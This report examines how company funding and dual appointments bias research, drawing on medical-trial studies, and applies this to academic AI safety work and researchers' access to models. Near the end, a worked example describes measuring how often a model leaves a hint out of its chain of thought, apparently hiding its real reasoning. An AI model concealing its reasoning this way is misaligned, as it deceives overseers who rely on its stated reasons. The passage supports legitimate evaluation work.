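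The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Only four papers compared findings on harms, too few to support a useful comparison.

Sponsored studies did better than other studies on blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment, and about equally well on the other standard checks of methodological quality. A reader checking the methods of a single sponsored trial would often find nothing wrong.

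Oostrom found that companies test better drugs and choose weak competitors to test them against, both of which could improve their results. To remove these differences, Oostrom compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same competitors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial.

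Most of this gap came from publication bias. Trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, and the gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Sponsors didn't seem to choose doses, patients or trial lengths that favoured their drugs. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to require pre-registration, in which researchers enter a trial in a public register before it starts. Other rules and habits changed in the same period, so pre-registration may not explain the whole decrease.

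A funder's control over a trial may matter more than the funding itself. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight studies, covering 2,725 trials, that compared similar trials with different funding. Overall, company funding made no statistically significant difference to the estimated benefit of a treatment. But in the studies that assessed the risk of the funder influencing a trial's design, conduct, analysis or reporting, trials at high risk exaggerated the benefit by 12% on average.

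Nejstgaard and colleagues asked for confirmation because this result differs from earlier ones. Several of these researchers are now building a database of 4,936 trials, described in Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues' *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. Their preliminary estimate, based on only about a fifth of the data, is that company-funded trials exaggerate benefits by about 10%.

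Some researchers object to marking a study down for its funding alone, as in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (2024). That commentary describes a survey of three major journals, which found that industry-funded trials were blinded and posted their results in a public register more often than other trials. The industry-funded trials were also smaller and more likely to compare a drug with a placebo.

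If control is what matters, papers a dual appointee writes for the company carry more risk than university papers the company partly funded. The company can influence how its own staff design and report their work, but a grant to a university may give it no say in either.

### Personal ties

Funding usually goes to an institution, whereas someone with a dual appointment receives a salary personally. Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, tried to separate personal payments from funding. They took a random sample of 195 drug studies published in 2013 and searched for payments, excluding research grants, from the drug's manufacturer to the first and last authors, who usually make the main decisions.

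Of the 397 lead investigators, 58% had a financial tie. Consulting or advisory fees were the most common, at 39%, while 13% had an employee relationship and 10% owned shares. The drug being tested succeeded in 78% of the studies with a tie and 52% of those without one. After adjusting for industry funding, the odds of a positive result were 3.57 times as high when a lead investigator had a tie. This odds ratio makes the difference seem larger than it is, because even the unadjusted gap between 78% and 52% gives an odds ratio of 3.2.

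Ahn and colleagues can't show that the ties changed the results. Companies look for leading experts, who may get to test the most promising drugs. Negative trials by investigators with ties may also be less likely to be published. *The ties that bind*, an editorial by Lundh and Bero (2017) published alongside Ahn's study, explains that earlier studies of trial authors' ties reached conflicting results partly because people with ties often run company-funded trials. In Ahn's sample, 84% of industry-funded trials had an investigator with a tie, compared with 31% of the others.

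The editorial also pointed out the surprising finding that industry funding itself had no association with favourable results once the analysis included personal ties, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Investigators Financial Ties Come Under Close Scrutiny*. This is hard to reconcile with the Cochrane review, and it may mean that 195 studies were too few to separate the effect of trial funding from that of investigators' personal ties.

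A dual appointee's university research most closely resembles a trial run without industry funding by someone with a personal tie to industry. The study is least informative about these trials. The estimated odds ratio was 2.53, but the plausible range ran from 0.42 to 15, so ties could have been associated with fewer positive results or with many more.

Employment by the company is also associated with favourable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 91% of those with an industry-affiliated author and 79% of those without. These figures aren't adjusted for funding, and trials funded entirely by companies also had more favourable results. An industry-affiliated author may be a full-time company scientist with no university post.

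Industry ties can also disadvantage a rival's product. In trials of two diabetes drugs, results were less favourable to a drug when a competitor sponsored the study, according to *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*. Results were also more often favourable when the corresponding author had ties to the sponsor. A professor with a post at one AI developer could therefore have a conflict of interest when testing any developer's model.

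### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Journals mostly handle these ties by requiring disclosure, on the theory that readers will then discount the findings as much as they should. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this theory with jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They then suggested a value to estimators, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high.

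The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon, according to Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| What the adviser was paid for | Did the estimator know? | Average advice | Advice above the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

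Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. An estimator would have had to discount the advice by an extra $4 to do as well as without disclosure, but Cain and colleagues found that people generally discount biased advice too little.

The researchers suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. Advisers may expect the audience to discount their advice and raise the number to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

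A warning may not help the audience much either. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. The students' estimates shifted towards the suggested answers. Telling students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to guess too high, or too low, made no significant difference.

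*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes three later experiments that were more favourable to disclosure. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and audiences learned how good earlier advice had been. Church and Kuang found the same when audiences could punish bad advice. Sah found that disclosure reduced bias where professional norms put the client first, as in medicine.

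Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to recognize. Koch and Schmidt, for instance, gave advisers a very narrow range for the true value, so anyone who went outside it was plainly lying. A doctor who prescribes too many of a sponsor's pills may sincerely believe patients need them, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection applies well to safety research. A professor who tests an employer's model chooses the tests, the threshold for failure and the wording of the summary, and can usually give a respectable reason for each choice.

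The students who gave advice about a jar of coins were also anonymous and didn't show their reasoning, whereas a professor who publishes a paper has a reputation to protect and has to describe the methods. The experiments show that disclosure can backfire, but they are weak evidence that it usually does in academic papers.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learn of an adviser's conflict of interest can feel pressure to follow the advice anyway, because rejecting it would look like distrust. The pressure eases when they can decline in private. A PhD student who learns that their supervisor owns shares in an AI company might feel similar pressure when the supervisor recommends a topic, and the student can't easily decline in private.

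### How doctors respond to disclosure

*A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested how disclosure affects professional readers. The researchers showed 269 internal medicine specialists short summaries of trials of three made-up drugs, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). The trial's rigor and the funding disclosure varied at random across the summaries.

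The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones. But when a drug company had funded a trial, they considered it less rigorous, had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug, whatever the trial's quality. They trusted trials most when the US National Institutes of Health, a public body, had funded them, according to NEJM Clinician.

This worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought that a trial's methods should largely determine its credibility, according to a summary from the Petrie-Flom Center (2012). The NEJM commentary praised the doctors instead. Later evidence mostly supports the doctors. Cochrane found that standard checks of a trial's methods didn't explain the more favourable results of sponsored studies, and Oostrom traced most of the gap for psychiatric drugs to trials that were never published. Reading a published trial's methods doesn't reveal these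 missing trials, so some discount is reasonable even for a well-run study, although it is unfair to a company that publishes everything.

Another experiment gave a different result, reported in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, no evidence of a large impact on general practitioners' confidence in conclusions*. General practitioners read summaries of real drug trials that named no funder, named only the funder, or also gave the authors' financial conflicts. The disclosures may have had little effect because all the trials had industry funding, so the doctors had no publicly funded trial to compare them with. Together, the two experiments suggest that professional readers sometimes react to a disclosure, but they don't show that readers discount the findings by the right amount.

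### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examines company funding of computer science and compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. Mohamed Abdalla, who later co-led the survey of language-processing papers with company authors, explained the argument in the Future of Life Institute's *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020).

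In the 1950s, after a magazine article about smoking and lung cancer had frightened customers, a public relations firm advised the tobacco companies to fund academics. The companies set up the Council for Tobacco Research, with distinguished scientists on its advisory board. Internal documents released in later lawsuits showed that the council refused to fund any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking was dangerous. In one trial, the companies' lawyers tried to prove social responsibility by presenting a list of the universities the council had supported.

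Abdalla argued that 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI, fund academics for the same reasons tobacco companies did: to look responsible, to influence universities and the questions individual scientists study, and to find sympathetic academics. Abdalla noted that such companies were top sponsors of the main machine-learning conferences, and asked whether health researchers would let tobacco companies sponsor a conference on smoking policy.

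The tobacco council could choose honest scientists who were working on questions harmless to the industry, so it didn't need to bribe anyone to falsify results. An AI company can do the same when it chooses which professors to hire.

The comparison with tobacco is weaker as evidence about motives. Court documents revealed what the tobacco companies intended, while a list of conference sponsors shows only who paid. Abdalla accepted that some people in technology companies may want to improve society and blamed the profit motive for the rest. His interviewer, Lucas Perry, noted that real responsibility would have meant dismantling the tobacco industry, whereas technology companies might only have to give up some short-term profit. AI developers have also published research on dangers in their own products, while tobacco companies denied the dangers of theirs. The argument mostly concerns grants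 and sponsorship, which leave a professor employed only by the university.

### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Social media research resembles AI safety research more closely than tobacco research does, because scientists depend on the platforms for data. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records to find which authors had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft.

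They found such ties on 49% of the articles, but only 20% mentioned one anywhere, including in the affiliations or acknowledgements. Among the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Disclosure seems to be better in medicine, though the definitions differ. Ahn and colleagues found undisclosed payments for 34 of the 231 investigators with ties, or about 15%.

Editors and reviewers had ties as well. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had an editor with a recent company tie, and none of those papers disclosed it. Allowing for anonymous reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five was free of ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. This assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named, which may not be true.

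"Ties" is also a broad term here. Most were past collaborations, so an author who once wrote a paper with a Google researcher could count as much as one on Google's payroll. Only 8% of the articles listed a company employee as an author. But the public records missed many ties. When the team checked editors' CVs, they found that public data showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

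Articles with company ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and scarce in research on how platforms work. This might suit the companies, since it directs attention to users instead of products. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether companies changed scientists' interests or supported scientists whose interests already suited them. Outsiders also can't easily check the list of ties, because the team withheld the data to protect the people in it.

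A dual appointment is easier to spot than most of these ties if the author lists both employers. For AI safety, the study is mainly a warning about the consulting, gifts and past jobs that don't appear in a paper.

### Where the medical comparison fails

The medical findings should apply broadly to safety research, because in both fields companies control material that researchers need, honest people make many judgement calls, and disappointing results can go unpublished. The specific figures don't apply, because drug trials have features that safety research lacks.

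Oostrom could estimate publication bias because earlier reviewers had collected unpublished trials from registers, regulators and companies. AI safety has no registered trials, so outsiders have no list to check for results that a developer did not publish. Publication bias could be larger than in medicine, and nobody would be able to measure it.

Trials of antidepressants also use standard measures of success, so a reviewer can tell which results favour the sponsor. Safety research has few agreed measures, and some studies help a company whatever they find. If a test for deception finds nothing, the company can call its model safe, but an alarming result can also work in its favour. Researchers who copied Ahn's design would therefore have trouble deciding which papers to count as favourable.

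Independent researchers can also test a drug that is already on sale, as they did with Effexor and Prozac, but they can't repeat an experiment on an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access. If the model has open weights, however, checking an experiment can be far cheaper than repeating a $35 million medical trial. Barak's students at Harvard repeated a published safety experiment as coursework.

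### Disclosure in AI publishing

When Bosten and Kleinberg wrote in early 2025, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language processing, did not require authors to state their conflicts of interest, although academic journals required this of the same researchers. Bosten and Kleinberg proposed a short statement or a checkbox at submission. This would take almost no effort, but an ACL rule wouldn't cover safety papers at general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, or those that companies post on their own websites.

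Without a disclosure statement, readers have only the listed affiliations. "University of Toronto and Anthropic" under an author's name shows that the author has two employers, but not whether the company pays for one day a week or four, or whether the author owns shares that could lose value because of the paper's findings.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, says that all authors should report their conflicts of interest and any steps taken to limit the effect of those conflicts on the trial. Its examples of financial ties include salary support, shares or options, consulting and patents. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* covers similar ties in the plan for a trial, which is written before there are any results.

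Listed affiliations also leave out jobs that have ended. The social media study applied the journals' time limits for competing interests (three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*). David Duvenaud left Anthropic in October 2024, so a three-year limit would cover that job until October 2027, even on papers that list only the University of Toronto as his affiliation.

Company review before publication is even harder to detect, because the listed affiliations are the same whether the company never read the paper or removed its most important result. Authors could say in one sentence whether the company had the right to change or block the paper and whether it used that right.

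## Safeguards and other routes to company models

Such a sentence would show readers how much control a company had over a paper, but it wouldn't reduce that control. Professors could reduce it by negotiating better terms before accepting a company post, and some could get the access to models they need without a post.

### Better terms for dual appointments

Nobody seems to have compared dual appointees who had safeguards in their contracts with those who didn't, so the case for the terms below rests on reasoning and on experience with similar arrangements.

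A limit on company time addresses conflict of commitment. In September 2018 Axios reported Oren Etzioni's suggestion that professors split their time equally between the university and the company, instead of giving the company 80%. This would raise their university time from one day a week to two and a half. Equal splits existed by 2019, but no study shows whether students did better under them. A limit does little about conflict of interest, since half a company salary can still be more than a professor earns from the university.

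An end date on a dual appointment makes both employers decide again whether the arrangement is working. Many of the posts that Morrisett and colleagues heard about had no end date. Leaves of absence normally have one, but people don't always return. David Duvenaud went back to the University of Toronto, while Samuel Bowman is still on leave from NYU. An end date therefore works only if the university is prepared to refuse an extension. The contract would also have to let PhD students finish theses that depend on their adviser's access to company models.

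A written right to publish matters most for safety research. Stanford's terms for outside employers protect only a professor's Stanford work. A stronger clause would also cover company work and set a deadline for objections. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, could serve as a template. Companies that sign it may not delay or block an outside evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would increase the danger.

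A professor might secure the right to publish by accepting a lower salary. Industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbid it, according to *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*. But a publication clause can't help if the professor decides against writing a paper because of loyalty to the company, which Geoffrey Hinton's account of leaving Google suggests can happen.

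Recusal would stop a dual appointee from reviewing papers about models made by their company or its rivals. One professor's recusal would have little effect on reviewing. But at a conference where about 30% of authors work for companies, a strict rule for everybody would leave fewer reviewers and exclude some of the people who know the models best.

A second adviser with no company tie gives a student someone to consult when the first adviser recommends a topic that the company likes. The second adviser could also ask who owns the student's work, which AI100's *What should the roles of academia and industry be* (2021) identified as an ethical problem when a company partly owns the adviser's output. A co-supervisor from the company wouldn't be independent enough for this role. A university colleague has to find the time, and may not be allowed to see the company data the thesis depends on.

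A ban on company shares removes the most direct reward for a favourable paper. Anthropic already prefers outside evaluators who hold no shares in it, and a university could ask its dual appointees to hold none. The appointees would still depend on the company for their salary, and giving up shares in a fast-growing company could cost them more than any of the other terms.

### What two access programmes allow

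Anthropic and OpenAI both give outside researchers credits to use their models through a programming interface (API). The table draws on Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* and OpenAI's programme page and *Sharing & publication policy*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | $1,000, or more in rare cases | Up to $1,000 |
| Models | Standard public models | Any public model |
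| Publication | No rule on the programme page | Research publications welcome; researchers should report security flaws to the company |
| Termination | Usual enforcement if prompts break the usage policy too often | Credits expire after 12 months; usual enforcement, with an appeal after a suspension |

Neither programme includes unreleased models, which Anthropic reserves for a very limited number of testing partners. Since anyone in a supported country can buy access to the same public models, the programmes mainly save researchers money.

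*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists the publication terms of both programmes as undisclosed. This seems too harsh on OpenAI, which directs applicants to its publication policy and makes the policy part of the contract through its *Business Terms*. The policy doesn't require researchers to get approval before publishing. However, OpenAI may take "appropriate actions to protect our users" in response to papers on security or misuse, and it doesn't define those actions.

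Safety researchers can also lose access because studying how to make a model misbehave involves sending it prompts that may break the usage policy. Anthropic grants no exemptions through its programme, but an outside researcher who works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process.

In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply to test forthcoming models. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed the company to review researchers' prompts and the models' answers, and to withdraw features without notice. The terms included no special rule on publication. It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses them.

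In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten academic access programmes as they stood in September, using an AI model to help classify their terms. Six gave no duration, and seven reported nothing about whether researchers used their awards or what came of them. Universities can also delay access. Lavinda had won a 25-seat workspace for a research team, but her university's policy required a review even of free AI tools. She reported that 18 days after asking for permission, she had received only an automated ticket. This is a single case, but a company post avoids this particular delay because the company provides the tools.

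### Testing as an outside evaluator

A few outside evaluators get to test models before release. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators question the model and read its answers, and sometimes its chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem before answering). Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations and lets evaluators train it further on data they choose. White-box access lets evaluators inspect and change all of these calculations.

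Evaluators with deeper access to a model can find dangers they would miss by only questioning it, but that access also makes the company's methods easier to copy. Charnock and colleagues think companies can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface. This could give outsiders much of the access a dual appointee has, without the company paying them a salary. In practice, evaluators often get only black-box access, for days rather than weeks.

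The European code sets a higher standard. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), before release signatories should give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, which may include internal calculations and chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues report that the code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. After release, evaluators should get free access to the chains of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company may skip these steps for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and it sets the criteria for choosing post-release evaluators.

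Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. Meta isn't on the list. The Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying law in August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so there has been little time to see how companies behave under it.

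A professor could also work for a government AI institute, which pays a public salary and may have access to unreleased models. Government researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. But the UK's institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the EU AI Office ran models in only one of its two roles in joint tests by an international network of institutes. A professor in such a post would not receive a company salary, but the post doesn't guarantee deep access, and the professor would still work for the university for the rest of the week.

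### Fellowships and third-party funding

Companies also pay for safety research by people they don't employ. The fellowship announced by OpenAI (2026) runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and provides a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor from the company. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce substantial work, such as a paper or dataset. Fellows get API credits but no access to internal systems, so the fellowship doesn't help them study unreleased models. A fellow who hopes for a job at OpenAI afterwards also has a reason to please the company.

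A third party can choose which projects to fund with AI companies' money, so that researchers don't need any one company's approval. Stephen Casper, who has pledged never to work for a big technology company, would accept AI companies' money on this basis. However, a third party that relies on the same companies every year may avoid projects that annoy them.

Other non-profit programmes rely on donors. A ten-week MATS fellowship this autumn offered mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. One month of that computing budget is eight times the usual award from either access programme.

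The concentration of donor funding is also a problem. According to Transformer, a small, close-knit group of donors linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, supports many programmes that train safety researchers, including MATS. Since January 2024, one of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on groups working on advanced AI. Researchers who depend on these donors may feel free to criticise a company but be less willing to question the donors' view of which risks matter.

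### Legal protection for testers

Legal protection addresses the fear that a company will sue testers or close their accounts. Many software companies promise not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith. Research on AI safety lacks comparable protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Someone who breaks into a chatbot's server to expose a weakness may therefore be better protected than someone who shows that the chatbot encourages self-harm.

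The existing promises leave companies a great deal of control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* found that Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. That discretion could discourage the researchers whose findings would most embarrass those companies.

In January, the security company HackerOne (2026) published standard terms that AI developers can adopt to authorise and protect good-faith testing. The terms are voluntary, and it is unclear how many frontier developers use them. The European code goes further by barring legal or technical retaliation against evaluators if they follow its rules on user data, public safety and disclosure. These protections make it safer for outsiders to test models they can already reach, but don't give them access to unreleased ones.

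### Public computing

Publicly funded computers could let universities build and study large models without a company's permission. In 2021 a US national commission recommended federal data collections and large-scale computing for researchers, according to AI100. The US government now allocates some computing through a pilot programme called NAIRR.

Switzerland has gone further. Two of its federal universities worked with the national supercomputing centre to build Apertus, a language model whose code, weights, training data and development process are all open. Outsiders could therefore study it with methods that require the original training data, such as the one Roger Grosse and colleagues used at Anthropic.

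Apertus isn't meant to compete with the most capable models, and public computing on this scale is unlikely to produce a model that can. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, according to Transformer. Public computing is therefore most useful for questions that researchers can answer with a somewhat weaker model.

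### One test by different researchers

A researcher could, for example, test whether an unreleased model hides its reasoning by asking it 1,000 exam questions twice, adding a hint towards a wrong answer the second time. If the model switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions, the hint probably influenced most of those answers. If its chain of thought doesn't mention the hint in 80 of those 200 cases, the model has apparently left out the real reason 40% of the time.

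What researchers could see and publish would depend on their access:

| Researcher | Model tested | What they could see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual appointee | The unreleased model | Full chain of thought and, if the company agrees, internal calculations, training data and versions saved during training | Whatever publication review allows |
| Outsider in an ordinary access programme | A public model | Answers and any reasoning the company displays | Results for the public model, usually without approval |
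| Outside evaluator with early access | The unreleased model, perhaps for a few days | Answers and sometimes the full chain of thought | Whatever the access agreement allows |
| Researcher using open weights | A released open model | Full chain of thought and internal calculations | Everything |

Outside evaluators need the full chain of thought because they can't tell from a summary alone whether the model or the summary left out the hint. With the full text, they could calculate the 40% figure within a few days, but would have little time to look for the cause.

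The dual appointee could do much more. They could repeat the test on versions saved during training to find out when the model began to leave out its reasons, then change the training to see whether the omissions stop. But the company might block the paper, and a student who helped might have nothing to put in a thesis.

With open weights, a researcher could look for the cause inside the model and publish the whole experiment for anyone to repeat. The result might not apply to the unreleased model, which could hide its reasoning far more or far less often. The work could still put pressure on companies, because once a test is public and well known, outsiders can ask a company for its model's score. They would notice a refusal more easily than the absence of a study they had never heard of.

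### The case for staying outside

Frazier and Bharat Chandar chose not to work at AI companies because they worry about who will understand the technology. They cite an OpenAI figure that, for the company's median researcher, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. They argue that people and organisations that can use AI this way will become more productive and more powerful, and that if nearly all experts join those organisations, governments will have to ask company employees how to regulate their employers.

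Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* that universities should stop trying to match company pay. They want universities to raise pay for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers and limit its growth for star professors, because important discoveries usually come from teams. They also want universities to promote academics for public work, such as maintaining free software or advising governments, and to protect them from corporate and political interference.

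This plan suits safety work that needs patience and independence, such as checking whether published methods hold up. It is less useful to a professor who wants to study an unreleased model. Universities may also struggle to pay for it, since Schneier and Sanders point to massive losses of federal funding in the United States.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged company researchers who prioritise safety to leave. He admitted that he had played down the dangers for years because he wanted to continue his research. He was a university professor then, so working outside a company doesn't necessarily prevent such self-deception.

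The main reply is that outsiders don't know the strongest models well enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced systems, and that work done without access to them can seem less relevant. Outsiders also face delays in publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in this field. By then a newer model may have replaced the one in the paper.

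This reply is convincing for research on how a new model came to behave as it does, but much less so for theory or for developing tests on open models. It also assumes that a company post brings access to the company's models, but some employees report having little more access than academics do. A professor considering a dual appointment should therefore ask the company to state in writing which models they may study and whether they may use them for projects the company didn't choose.
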